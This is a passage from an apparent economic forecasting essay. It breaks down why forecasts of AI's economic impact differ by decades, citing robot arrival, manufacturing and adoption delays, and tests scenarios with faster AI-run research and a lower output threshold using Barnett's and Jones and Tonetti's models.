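Two forecasters who agree completely about AI can thus differ by 33 years about when it will affect the economy. Ten of those years come from when the robot arrives, ten from how fast manufacturers build it and thirteen from how fast firms adopt it. The stand-in argument can affect all three estimates, because teleoperated robots provide evidence about robot bodies, and offshoring about how firms take on new kinds of labour. The argument doesn't help predict whether remote AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

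If AI-run research halved every delay after 2030, the dates would be 2036 in the fast case and about 2052 in the slow case. The gap between them would shrink to 16 or 17 years, because the slow case has more delay to cut and its date would move up more.

A lower threshold changes the dates even more. If a 50% rise in output counts as large, the same version of Barnett's model can reach it without robots, provided that half of the displaced workers move to on-site jobs. The dates then depend only on the adoption delay and become 2032 and 2045. With Jones and Tonetti's lower elasticity and nobody changing jobs, remote AI can't produce even a 50% rise, so a large rise again requires robots.
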